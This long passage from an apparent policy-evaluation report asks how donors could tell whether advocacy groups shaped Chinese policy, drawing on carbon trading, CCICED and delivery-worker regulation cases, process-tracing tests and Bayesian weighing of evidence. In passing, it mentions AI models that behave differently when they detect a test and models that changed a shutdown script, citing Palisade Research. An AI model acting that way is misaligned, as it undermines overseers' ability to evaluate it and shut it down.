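The most ambitious claim by a foreign group concerns emissions trading, in which a government issues permits to pollute that companies can buy and sell. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American group, has promoted the idea in China for decades. EDF's *Helping the world's big emitters tackle climate change* describes the group as "a key partner" in China's planned carbon market. In *China's National ETS Open for Business*, an EDF vice president calls the group a "long-term and trusted Chinese government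 partner".

China's first national carbon trades came 30 years after EDF's first visit. Most of these dates come from *China's development of ETS as a GHG mitigating policy tool* (Heggelund, Stensdal and colleagues, 2019) and Scientific American's *China Will Start the World's Largest Carbon Trading Market*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | EDF's economist Dan Dudek makes his first trip to China for the group |
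| 2002 | China's environmental agency starts trials of trading in sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain |
| 2005 | The European Union starts promoting carbon trading to China |
| 2011 | The NDRC, the economic planning agency, approves seven carbon trading pilots |
| 2013–14 | The pilots begin |
| 2015 | Xi announces a national market during a visit to Washington |
| 2021 | National trading begins, for power companies |

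The Chinese government publicly honored EDF's work, which makes the case unusual. In 2004 it gave Dudek the Friendship Award, its highest honor for foreigners, according to *Taking profit out of polluting* (Xing 2016). EDF, then called Environmental Defense, said he had spent eight years working on acid rain with Chinese experts, officials and businesses. The award is good evidence that officials valued him, but it came seven years before the decision on carbon trading. The sulfur trials also went badly, because local governments didn't enforce the rules and there were few penalties for breaking them.

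It isn't even clear how much credit EDF deserves for the sulfur trials, because two accounts credit different foreign organizations. Xing reports that EDF helped set up the first scheme, in the city of Nantong, and that the government then expanded it to four provinces, three cities and one company. Heggelund and colleagues trace the same trials to a joint study by the Chinese and American environmental agencies in 1999, though both accounts could be right.

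Heggelund and colleagues made the main independent study of the carbon decision. They read Chinese plans and regulations, and between 2015 and 2017 they interviewed officials, academics, consultants and staff of international bodies. They compared eight features of Chinese and foreign schemes, such as how governments hand out permits. Two countries might choose the same design because they have the same problem, so the researchers used the interviews to check whether China had learned a feature from abroad.

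They concluded that domestic conditions had the most consistent effect, and that foreign ideas mattered most before 2011. But EDF was only one of many sources of those ideas. The European Union was also lobbying hard. China had about 60% of the world's projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme through which rich countries paid for emission cuts in poorer ones. Thousands of employees at Chinese companies learned about carbon credits through the scheme. The NDRC had another reason to prefer trading, because it would run a carbon market, while the finance ministry would run a carbon tax, the main alternative.

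Heggelund and colleagues mention EDF in a footnote listing organizations that provided training. In another footnote, they explain that they did not examine how think tanks and other outside experts advised policymakers, which is mostly how EDF would have influenced policy. Their study is therefore not evidence that EDF lacked influence.

EDF's strongest case for having had influence depends on one official, Xie Zhenhua. He headed the environmental agency and was responsible for the sulfur trials, and Scientific American names him among the people who worked with Dudek early on. He later became a vice chairman of the NDRC, where he successfully promoted carbon trading. Evidence is missing on whether he got the idea from Dudek and whether the NDRC would have chosen a market without Xie. Process tracing, which checks each step in such a chain, would need Xie's own account.

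Dudek doesn't seem to have expected the national market. In January 2016 he said that five years earlier he would have thought Xi's announcement "improbable" (Harvey 2016, *Green Group Offers Firsthand Account of China's Cap and Trade Evolution*). This is slight evidence that he didn't steer the decision, though he could have done so without expecting to succeed.

EDF has a stronger claim to have helped prepare people to run the market. Valerie Karplus, an economist at MIT, told Scientific American that some younger Chinese scientists who had worked with EDF and the US Environmental Protection Agency on acid rain were now working on the details of carbon trading. EDF says it also spent years working with the China Electricity Council, the power companies' trade group, to prepare the industry. However, *Policy Infusion Through Capacity Building and Project Interaction* (Biedenkopf, Van Eynde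 and Walker, 2017) found that China's NDRC played a key role in steering foreign training projects.

Eight years after the decision, a careful study confirmed that foreign ideas had helped bring carbon trading to China, but it could not confirm EDF's role.

### The China Council

Foreign experts also have an official channel for environmental advice, the China Council for International Cooperation on Environment and Development (CCICED). The council began in 1992 with the Chinese government's approval. It brings together senior Chinese and foreign experts and sends recommendations to the State Council and central ministries. No foreign AI safety group is known to have such formal access.

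The council claims to have contributed to many environmental policies, and it keeps unusually thorough records. Its chief advisers' support team has reported on the impact of its recommendations every year since 2008, according to CCICED (2020). CCICED (2016) presents a table that links the council's recommendations to the past year's major policy changes. CCICED (2024), the seventeenth report in the series, and CCICED (2025) also compare recommendations with policy changes, the latter on subjects that include the carbon market.

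This shows that the council's advice resembles Chinese policy, but it is weak evidence that the advice caused the policy. The team starts with existing policies and looks for similar recommendations, and with enough of both, some will match by chance. The influence could also run the other way, if senior Chinese members know what the ministries are planning and the council then recommends it.

In a report on the outcomes of its sixth five-year phase, CCICED says that the results are "not solely attributed" to its work and that major policies often take several years to get from research to adoption. An annual table will therefore miss some policies that CCICED influenced and include some that it didn't.

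The people who have vouched for the council were close to it. Len Good, who called it "a superb innovative instrument", was its international vice chair and the president of CIDA, the Canadian aid agency that supported it. Han Zheng, who praised its work in a 2019 speech to the council, was its chair. He was also China's executive vice premier, so his praise shows that the council had access to the top of the government, but it is weak evidence of the council's influence.

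Outside reviewers could run a better test with few resources. They would compare a year's new policies with two unlabeled lists of earlier recommendations, one from the council and one from a body that works on the same subjects, such as the World Bank. If the council's list matched the policies no better than the other list, its table would show only that the council gives standard advice.

### Two domestic campaigns

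The work of Chinese groups has sometimes been easier to trace, because part of a dispute took place in public. Tang and Zhan's *Political Opportunities, Resource Constraints, and Policy Advocacy of Environmental NGOs in China* describes a case from 2005, when the authorities in Beijing were assessing the environmental impact of a project at Yuanmingyuan, a historic park, without consulting the public. Three environmental groups criticized them and asked the national environmental agency to intervene. The agency got involved, public hearings followed, and the assessors revised their report. Outsiders could learn what the groups had asked for and what happened next without waiting years.

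The groups probably deserve some credit, but the agency had its own reasons to act. Tang and Zhan note that central and local governments often have different environmental priorities, and that central officials sometimes use environmental groups to send messages to local governments. If the agency wanted to discipline Beijing's officials, it might have welcomed the complaint or acted without it.

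Greenovation Hub, an environmental group in Beijing, worked more quietly. In 2017 it joined the governing body of the Green Finance Committee, whose experts come from the central bank, financial regulators and large state banks. The committee was helping to write an initiative on the environmental risks of Chinese investment abroad. Greenovation Hub's staff say they drafted the part on the Paris climate agreement and the United Nations' development goals, and that the official draft included their suggestion. If so, the group influenced a text, but one written by professional bodies rather than a ministry, which makes it more like the AIIA's commitments than a CAC regulation.

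The academic account of this success appeared in 2024, seven years later. It relies mainly on seven interviews with the group's staff, along with documents and observation at climate conferences. The researcher saw that the group knew influential people, but could not confirm by direct observation that officials had adopted its ideas. Another member of the drafting team would be a better witness. One staff member said that several organizations usually push for the same policy in China, so the group can't be certain which of them was responsible.

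Greenovation Hub's main failure is just as informative. In 2020 it and a few other groups studied the coal-fired power plants that China was building abroad. Experts and policymakers rejected their proposals, and the staff were told that the subject was too sensitive for China's image. In 2021 China announced that it would stop building such plants. An outsider who hadn't heard the staff's account of the rejection might well have credited the group with this decision, because it came a year after the research. The research could still have had a delayed effect, but the dates alone don't show it.

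### What makes advocacy succeed

Researchers know more about which Chinese groups engage in advocacy than about which ones succeed. Dai and Spires (2017) wrote that too little was still known even about what NGO advocacy in China looks like.

Tang and Zhan followed the same environmental groups over several years. They contacted about 50 and interviewed the leaders of 28 between 2003 and 2005. By 2010, four of the 28 had closed. They interviewed 11 of the remaining 24 again and used websites and other published material for the rest. Six of the 24 had come to work mainly on advocacy, which meant making demands on the state, trying to improve how it worked, or holding officials to account. These six included four of the eight surviving groups in Beijing and two of the 16 elsewhere.

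All six groups were legally registered, most had secure funding, and their leaders were well connected. Three of the leaders were current or former professors, and one was a senior reporter at a state news agency. This suggests that money and connections help a group speak up. But the sample was small and not random, and Tang and Zhan counted activities rather than results. They also warn that connections to the party-state may limit what a group is willing to advocate.

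One of the most direct effects in their study came from a group leader who was elected village head and closed a few polluting firms. Local firms opposed the leader's reelection, and the leader lost.

*Participation without Contestation* (2022), an article in *The China Quarterly*, used a survey of registered NGOs in three Chinese provinces and found that those with more autonomy were more active in dealing directly with the government but more hesitant to mobilize the public. Concordia fits this pattern, since it is independent and works through committees and forums rather than public campaigns. The survey measured how groups tried to influence policy, but not whether officials acted differently as a result.

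The political scientist Jessica Teets (2024) rates conference reports and consultations as more effective than media publicity and public comments. If that also applies to AI, the write-up that organizers of a WAIC forum give officials afterwards may matter more than who attended.

Groups may also succeed because officials already wanted their advice. Noakes argues in *New Frontiers In China's Third Sector Development* that government demand matters more than a group's skills or money, and that groups should fit their goals to official priorities. Greenovation Hub's experience supports this, since it succeeded in 2017, when green investment abroad was high on the government's agenda, and failed in 2020, when coal plants abroad were an embarrassment.

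This is sensible advice for a group, but following it makes influence harder to demonstrate. Suppose officials would adopt 60% of the proposals that suit them even without lobbying, and 70% with it. If a group makes ten such proposals, officials will adopt about seven, but only one because of the group's work. Suppose another group makes ten proposals that officials dislike, and they adopt one, which they would not have done without lobbying. The first group can list seven successes and the second only one, although each has changed one policy.

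Most of this research also depends on what the groups say about themselves. Noakes reports that competition for grants leads some grassroots groups to exaggerate their abilities, and they may do the same with researchers. The emissions trading study is stronger because it also draws on interviews with officials. However, Heggelund, Stensdal and Duan, who co-wrote it, later stated in *China's Carbon Market* (2022) that their research drew partly on their own work in international carbon market projects, so they were not complete outsiders.

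### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outsiders can measure the results of environmental policy more easily than those of AI policy. *Evaluating Power Sector Emissions under China's Regional Carbon ETS Pilots* (Chen, 2022) used satellite data to study the pilots' effect on sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants. Researchers can observe plants by satellite without the companies' permission, and the plants stay in the same place for decades. Duke Kunshan University reported that, in 2019, emissions from companies in Shanghai's pilot were down 8.7% in electricity, 12.6% in petrochemicals and 14% in steel. Those figures alone don't prove that the pilot worked, but researchers can compare the companies with similar ones in cities without a pilot.

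AI policy offers fewer such comparisons. The CAC's regulations apply to the whole country at once. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their own AI regulations in 2022, but mainly to promote the industry. Developers also replace their models within months, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Measuring a policy's results doesn't show who influenced it, however. Even if satellites proved that carbon trading had cut pollution by a fifth, we wouldn't know how much EDF had contributed. Pilots are more useful for tracing influence when their designs differ, as China's did. Beijing could fine companies that broke the rules, while Tianjin imposed no financial penalties. If a foreign group had advised only one of the two cities, an assessor could check whether that city's rules were closer to the group's proposals. Even then, the keenest cities might have sought the most advice,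 which would make the effect of the advice hard to isolate. Shenzhen, for example, was keen enough to ask to join when it wasn't on the original list of pilots, and it started before all the others.

Pilots can also show where a detail of a national rule came from. Heggelund and colleagues describe how Shanghai reduced its limit on daily price movements from 30% to 10% in 2015, and how the national market later used 10% too. Someone who had advised Shanghai on that change could claim a small part in the national rule. But 10% has long been the usual daily limit for shares on China's main stock markets, so the drafters could have chosen it without Shanghai's example.

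EDF also worked in a friendlier political climate than AI groups do. Most of its early work came before the overseas NGO law put foreign groups under police supervision, and emissions permits have never been part of a technology race with the United States. Even in environmental policy, where officials often welcomed advice, they rejected the coal research because the subject was sensitive. A foreign AI safety group could therefore probably expect less influence than the environmental record suggests, and less acknowledgment of it from officials.

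AI policy also moves faster than this kind of research. Heggelund and colleagues began their interviews four years after the 2011 decision and published their study four years later. On the same schedule, interviews about the 2023 generative AI regulation would begin in 2027, and the results would appear in 2031. Sheehan traced the recommendation algorithm rules in less than three years, but advisers were willing to talk to him.

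The faster pace does help assessors by giving them more decisions to study. TC260 revises its safety framework every year, so an assessor can compare a group's proposals with each new version, whereas researchers who study the carbon market have one main decision to explain.

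## How can insider testimony and weak clues be combined into a judgement?

Advisers involved in drafting China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms told Sheehan that the outcry over a magazine article about food delivery riders had prompted Article 20, which protects workers' pay and rest. Such testimony is usually better evidence than a borrowed term or an invitation, but an assessor still has to weigh it against the other evidence.

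### The delivery workers

In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine owned by a state publishing house, ran a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". Meituan and Ele.me had about 98% of the delivery market, and their algorithms set deadlines that riders could often meet only by running red lights and riding against traffic. The news site Sixth Tone reported at the time that, according to the article, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2017. The magazine drew on dozens of interviews and on research by Chinese sociologists such as Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had themselves borrowed ideas from American scholars.

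The article got more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a month, according to Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. State media joined in the criticism, and the government acted the following summer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | *Renwu* publishes its investigation |
| January 2021 | An Ele.me rider self-immolates over unpaid wages |
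| July 7, 2021 | The State Council calls on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms |
| Mid-July 2021 | Eight national bodies, led by the labor ministry, issue guidelines on gig workers |
| Later in July 2021 | Seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, tell platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" for riders |
| August 27, 2021 | The CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms cover workers in Article 17 |
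| December 31, 2021 | The final rules cover them in Article 20 |

The sociologists and journalists apparently didn't need access to the CAC. They published their work, and the CAC, which monitors online discussion, noticed how angry people were. A foundation that had paid for Sun's research could have claimed a small share of the credit for a Chinese regulation, even though a search for invitations or committee seats would have found nothing.

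Both companies loosened their deadlines. In July 2022, an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. But Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work is still grueling, and in October 2026 the labor ministry proposed its own rules.

### What the advisers' testimony is worth

The advisers' account is better evidence than a matching term because it explains why the clause was included. The name "deep synthesis" suggests that Tencent's term reached the CAC, but it doesn't show how, or whether Tencent's arguments reached it too. The advisers had been close to the drafting and could say why delivery workers were on the agenda. They also credited a magazine, which did nothing for their own reputations, so their account is harder to doubt than if they had claimed the idea themselves.

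The testimony could still mislead. Advisers may know why experts proposed a clause but only guess why officials kept it. The *Renwu* article was famous by the time Sheehan spoke to them, and people easily come to remember the best-known explanation for a decision as the real one. Crediting the article was also comfortable when speaking to a foreigner, because it showed the government responding to public anger. Riders had also been striking, but an adviser would have been less likely to credit the strikes because police had often detained the riders' leaders.

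The number of witnesses also matters, but Sheehan doesn't say how many advisers told him this or whether he mentioned the article first. Two advisers who had heard the same explanation at the same workshop would provide little more evidence than one.

Fairfield (2015) praises a study of South Africa's move to democracy for including three long quotations from business leaders on how strikes and protests changed their minds. Readers can judge the words for themselves. Sheehan paraphrases his advisers without naming them, probably to protect them, so his readers have to rely on his summary.

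Even if testimony about what prompted a clause is accurate, the clause might have been written anyway. Sheehan and Du point out that the article came out just as the government was turning against the big internet platforms. Officials soon canceled the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and later fined Meituan $530 million. A few years earlier, they write, the article might have been too inflammatory to publish. The campaign against the platforms might have produced some protection for riders without the article. The testimony makes it likely that the outcry put delivery workers into this particular regulation, but it is weaker evidence that they would otherwise have been left out.

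### Where the wording came from

The clause's wording and its subject come from different sources. The labor ministry's guidelines, translated in Pekingnology's *(New) labor rules for gig workers & Big Tech in China*, require platforms to consult workers about rules and algorithms on seven matters. The CAC's draft, which appears in Chinese and English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), lists four of the seven in the same order and in identical Chinese: the assignment of orders, the makeup and payment of wages, working hours, and rewards and penalties (订单分配、报酬构成及支付、工作时间、奖惩). The two English translations differ enough that the match isn't visible in them.

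Somebody almost certainly copied that list. The market regulator signed the guidelines, though the CAC did not, and it worked with the CAC on the riders' document the same month. The regulator could have passed the wording to the CAC, or the CAC's drafters could have read the published guidelines. The labor ministry could also have copied from an early CAC draft, since the CAC sends its drafts to other ministries before publishing them.

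The CAC's clause also mentions neither deadlines nor safety, although *Renwu* had written mostly about impossible deadlines and the accidents they caused. This fits an indirect route, in which the outcry prompted the government as a whole to act, the labor ministry made the policy, and the CAC adopted part of it. The advisers would still be right about what started the process, but an assessor who relied only on their testimony would miss the labor ministry, which may have had the most influence on what the clause said.

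### Four tests

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four standard tests for this kind of step-by-step checking, which is called process tracing. The tests differ in how much an assessor learns from finding a piece of evidence and how much from not finding it.

| Test | If the evidence is there | If it isn't | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | The AIIA issued its safety commitments seven months after the Seoul summit |
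| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim fails | A group's public comment can't have put delivery workers into the 2021 rules if they were already in the draft |
| Smoking gun | Strong support | Some doubt | TC260 described models that changed a shutdown script, as in Palisade Research's experiment |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is confirmed and its rivals fail | The claim fails | No known case; two internal CAC drafts and a memo explaining the change between them might qualify |

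Hoop tests are a good place to start, because many of them only require comparing dates. They also depend on describing each step accurately. For example, Sheehan introduces Article 20, the worker clause, right after a clause on monopolies that officials added between the draft and the final version, so a hurried reader could think the worker clause was new too. The list of main changes in Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, includes the monopoly clause but not the worker clause.

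A group whose claim fails a hoop test may make a smaller one. It could say that its comment didn't produce the worker clause but did strengthen it, since only the final version names workers' rights to be paid and to rest. This claim passes the test because the dates allow it, but little evidence supports it. China's Labor Law already lists pay and rest among workers' basic rights, so a CAC lawyer could have added them without outside advice.

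The political scientist James Mahoney notes that hoop and smoking-gun tests also weaken into straw-in-the-wind tests when there is considerable doubt about the facts. For example, Concordia's joint framework came out too late to be the source of TC260's 2024 sentence on loss of control, but outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished draft or a conversation came early enough.

Doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programs. In China it would probably be in a file that the CAC doesn't release. Most assessments will therefore have to combine several weak clues.

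### How to combine clues

The rule for combining evidence is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the evidence's diagnostic value. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a chance.

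Here is an invented example. A small group in Beijing has campaigned for a clause on AI agents, and a similar clause appears in a national standard. Before looking at the details, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the group influenced it. The assessor then learns two things:

- The clause uses a term that the group had been promoting. The assessor gives this a ratio of 2.
- The committee's staff had invited the group to a workshop. The assessor gives this a ratio of 1.5.

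If the two clues are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, or a chance of 43%. But they may not be independent. Perhaps a member of staff liked the term and invited the group because of it, or everyone at the workshop was already using it. If the clues together only double the original odds, the odds become 0.5, or a chance of 33%.

The difference comes from counting the same thing twice. The ratio for the second clue should reflect only what it adds for someone who already knows the first. In this example, the invitation adds nothing once the assessor knows about the term. A useful check, from Fairfield and Charman's *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), is that the order in which someone learns the evidence must not change the result. If the assessor had heard about the invitation first, its ratio would have been 1.5 and the term's only 1.33, which still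 multiply to 2.

Now a drafter tells the assessor that the clause came from the group. Suppose that 60% of drafters would say this if it were true, and 10% would say it if it were false, out of politeness or because they had misremembered. The ratio of 60% to 10% is 6, so the testimony multiplies the odds by 6, from 0.5 to 3. This raises the probability that the clause came from the group from 33% to 75%.

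The drafter's testimony moves the estimate much more than the two other clues do. But the result also depends heavily on where the assessor started:

| Chance before any evidence | After the term and the invitation | After the drafter's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% |
| 20% | 33% | 75% |
| 40% | 57% | 89% |

Two people can accept all the evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about this group's influence, because they started with different views of how often small groups influence national standards. Someone who thinks it almost never happens can still doubt that this group did it, while someone who thinks it happens often will be nearly convinced. They should therefore argue about how often it happens instead of about the testimony.

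There is no good data for choosing that starting point. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating all the explanations as equally likely, trying several starting points, or reporting only the ratio and letting readers supply their own starting point. The first option is risky here because an assessor who compares "the group did it" with "it didn't" would start at 50%, which seems far too generous for a small group. Reporting the ratio, which is 12 in this case, is probably the best choice for a donor with views of its own.

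The other numbers are also guesses. If the starting chance could be 10% to 30%, and the testimony could be worth 3 to 10, the answer ranges from 40% to 90%. An honest report would therefore say that the group probably had some influence, and would include the range if it gave the 75% figure.

Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is partly arbitrary, and one can reasonably object that it only makes guesswork look scientific. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022) argues in reply that anyone who draws a causal conclusion from a case makes such judgements anyway, and the calculation exposes them. Someone who writes that a borrowed term and an invitation "strongly suggest" influence has also chosen a ratio, but readers can't see or dispute it.

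Fairfield and Charman would drop the four tests, because evidence supports a claim by degrees rather than passing or failing it. Collier also warned against treating the categories as rigid, and in a 2019 note he recommended the newer methods. The tests still seem useful for deciding what evidence to look for, and the ratio for judging how strongly that evidence supports a claim.

### Name the alternatives

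"The group had no influence" is consistent with many different explanations of what happened, and a clue may be strong evidence against one and worthless against another. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is good evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it.

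In the invented case, the 80% chance that the group had no influence might consist of a 20% chance that a rival group was responsible and a 60% chance that officials acted alone. The rival had been promoting the same term. Suppose the term had a 30% chance of appearing if either group was responsible, and a 10% chance if officials acted alone:

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the term appearing | After |
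|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| The rival group | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Officials alone | 60% | 10% | 33% |

The group's chance rises to 33%, as it did with a ratio of 2. It rises no further because, as the table shows, the term made it less likely that officials acted alone but could not distinguish one group from the other. A second clue of the same kind would not distinguish them either, but a drafter who could remember which group came to the workshop would help a lot.

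These explanations also assume that only one party was responsible. Collier's 2019 note credits Sherry Zaks, another political scientist, with showing that rival explanations don't have to exclude each other. For example, the outcry and the labor ministry could both have been necessary for the delivery-worker clause. In such a case the assessor should judge each contribution separately, and the percentages no longer need to add up to 100.

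### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to write down what would count against influence before looking at the outcome. Otherwise an assessor who wants to find influence can explain away each failure. The labor ministry's October 2026 draft rules for gig work are a chance to try this. They would be China's first departmental rules protecting gig workers, according to People's Daily's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026), and the public could comment until November 8. Companies would have to respond within 48 hours when workers challenge their pay or an account ban, and have a person review the most serious decisions, as Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) describes. A group that asked for 24 hours should record now that a final 48-hour limit will count as a failure. It should also record that it can't take credit for the human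 review, which was already in the draft.

An assessor should also look for other possible sources of the clause. In an interview, the assessor should ask "where did this come from?" before mentioning the group. If the drafter in the invented example had only agreed with a leading question, the answer might have multiplied the odds by 2 instead of 6, and the final probability would have been 50% instead of 75%. The assessor should also ask who else wanted the clause and read what other ministries published in the preceding months. A search limited to the CAC's own documents would not have found the labor ministry's list.

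Checking similar policies that the group did not work on helps an assessor estimate how often a clue appears without any influence, which is the most neglected number. If an assessor checks 20 Chinese AI standards that the group never touched and finds its favorite term in eight of them, the term appears about 40% of the time anyway. The term's ratio then can't be more than 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, even if every standard the group influenced contains it. The comparison is imperfect because groups tend to choose subjects that officials already care about, and the term may be more common in policies on those subjects. In that case, the true ratio is even lower.

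The last safeguard is protecting sources. A Chinese adviser who discusses an unpublished draft with a foreigner may be breaking the law, so interviewers should ask only about published texts and not request documents. Removing names may not be enough to hide a source's identity. If six experts helped draft a regulation and two of them are engineers, "an engineer who advised on the drafting" narrows the search to two people. Descriptions of sources should be about as specific as Sheehan's "advisers involved in drafting the regulation", and no more.

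The drawback of this protection is that readers can't check a source they know nothing about. A second researcher could read the notes and confirm that the published summary is fair, but then one more person would know the names. Sometimes the assessor should do without the interview and accept a less certain answer. For example, telling donors which of two groups deserves credit for a clause isn't important enough to justify putting a law professor at risk.

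### When groups pursue the measure itself

Any of these clues can lose its value once groups know that donors are counting it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the same decade that the more an indicator matters to decisions, the more people will distort both the indicator and the work it was supposed to measure.

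The likelihood ratio shows what goes wrong. Take drafting credits on standards, again with invented numbers:

| | Before donors reward credits | After |
|---|---|---|
| Influential groups with a credit | 30% | 50% |
| Other groups with a credit | 5% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 2 |
| A 20% chance of influence rises to | 60% | 33% |

A credit is now much weaker evidence of influence than before, because groups without influence have learned how to get one. They might join obscure standards that nobody else wants to work on, or come to every meeting and say nothing. The field looks more successful because more groups, both with and without influence, now have credits. A donor who kept using the old ratio would overestimate nearly every group with a credit.

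China's advisory reports probably show the same effect. Once universities and cities began rewarding successful reports, professors and officials had reason to write whatever was most likely to be accepted. The number of reports grew quickly, but nobody seems to have shown that policy improved as a result.

If donors judge groups by such evidence, the damage to the groups' work may be worse than the damage to the evidence. If donors count borrowed terms, a group will do better by inventing catchy names than by improving an existing definition. If they count adopted clauses, it will propose things officials were going to do anyway. Persuading a regulator to drop a bad idea leaves nothing to count, so a group that follows the incentives will stop doing it. If donors want testimony, groups will ask officials for letters of thanks. Some officials will write them as a courtesy, which makes the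 letters poor evidence, and each letter would also be a written record of an official's ties to the group.

The first safeguard can make this problem worse, because announcing what will count as success also gives a group a target. The risk is smaller when each group makes predictions about its own project than when all groups are judged by the same measures, because a prediction about one clause is useless as a target for the next. Donors could also fund work they judge to be good in itself and choose a few finished projects at random for detailed study. Groups wouldn't know in advance which projects an assessor would study or which clues would matter, so they would have less reason to collect any particular clue.
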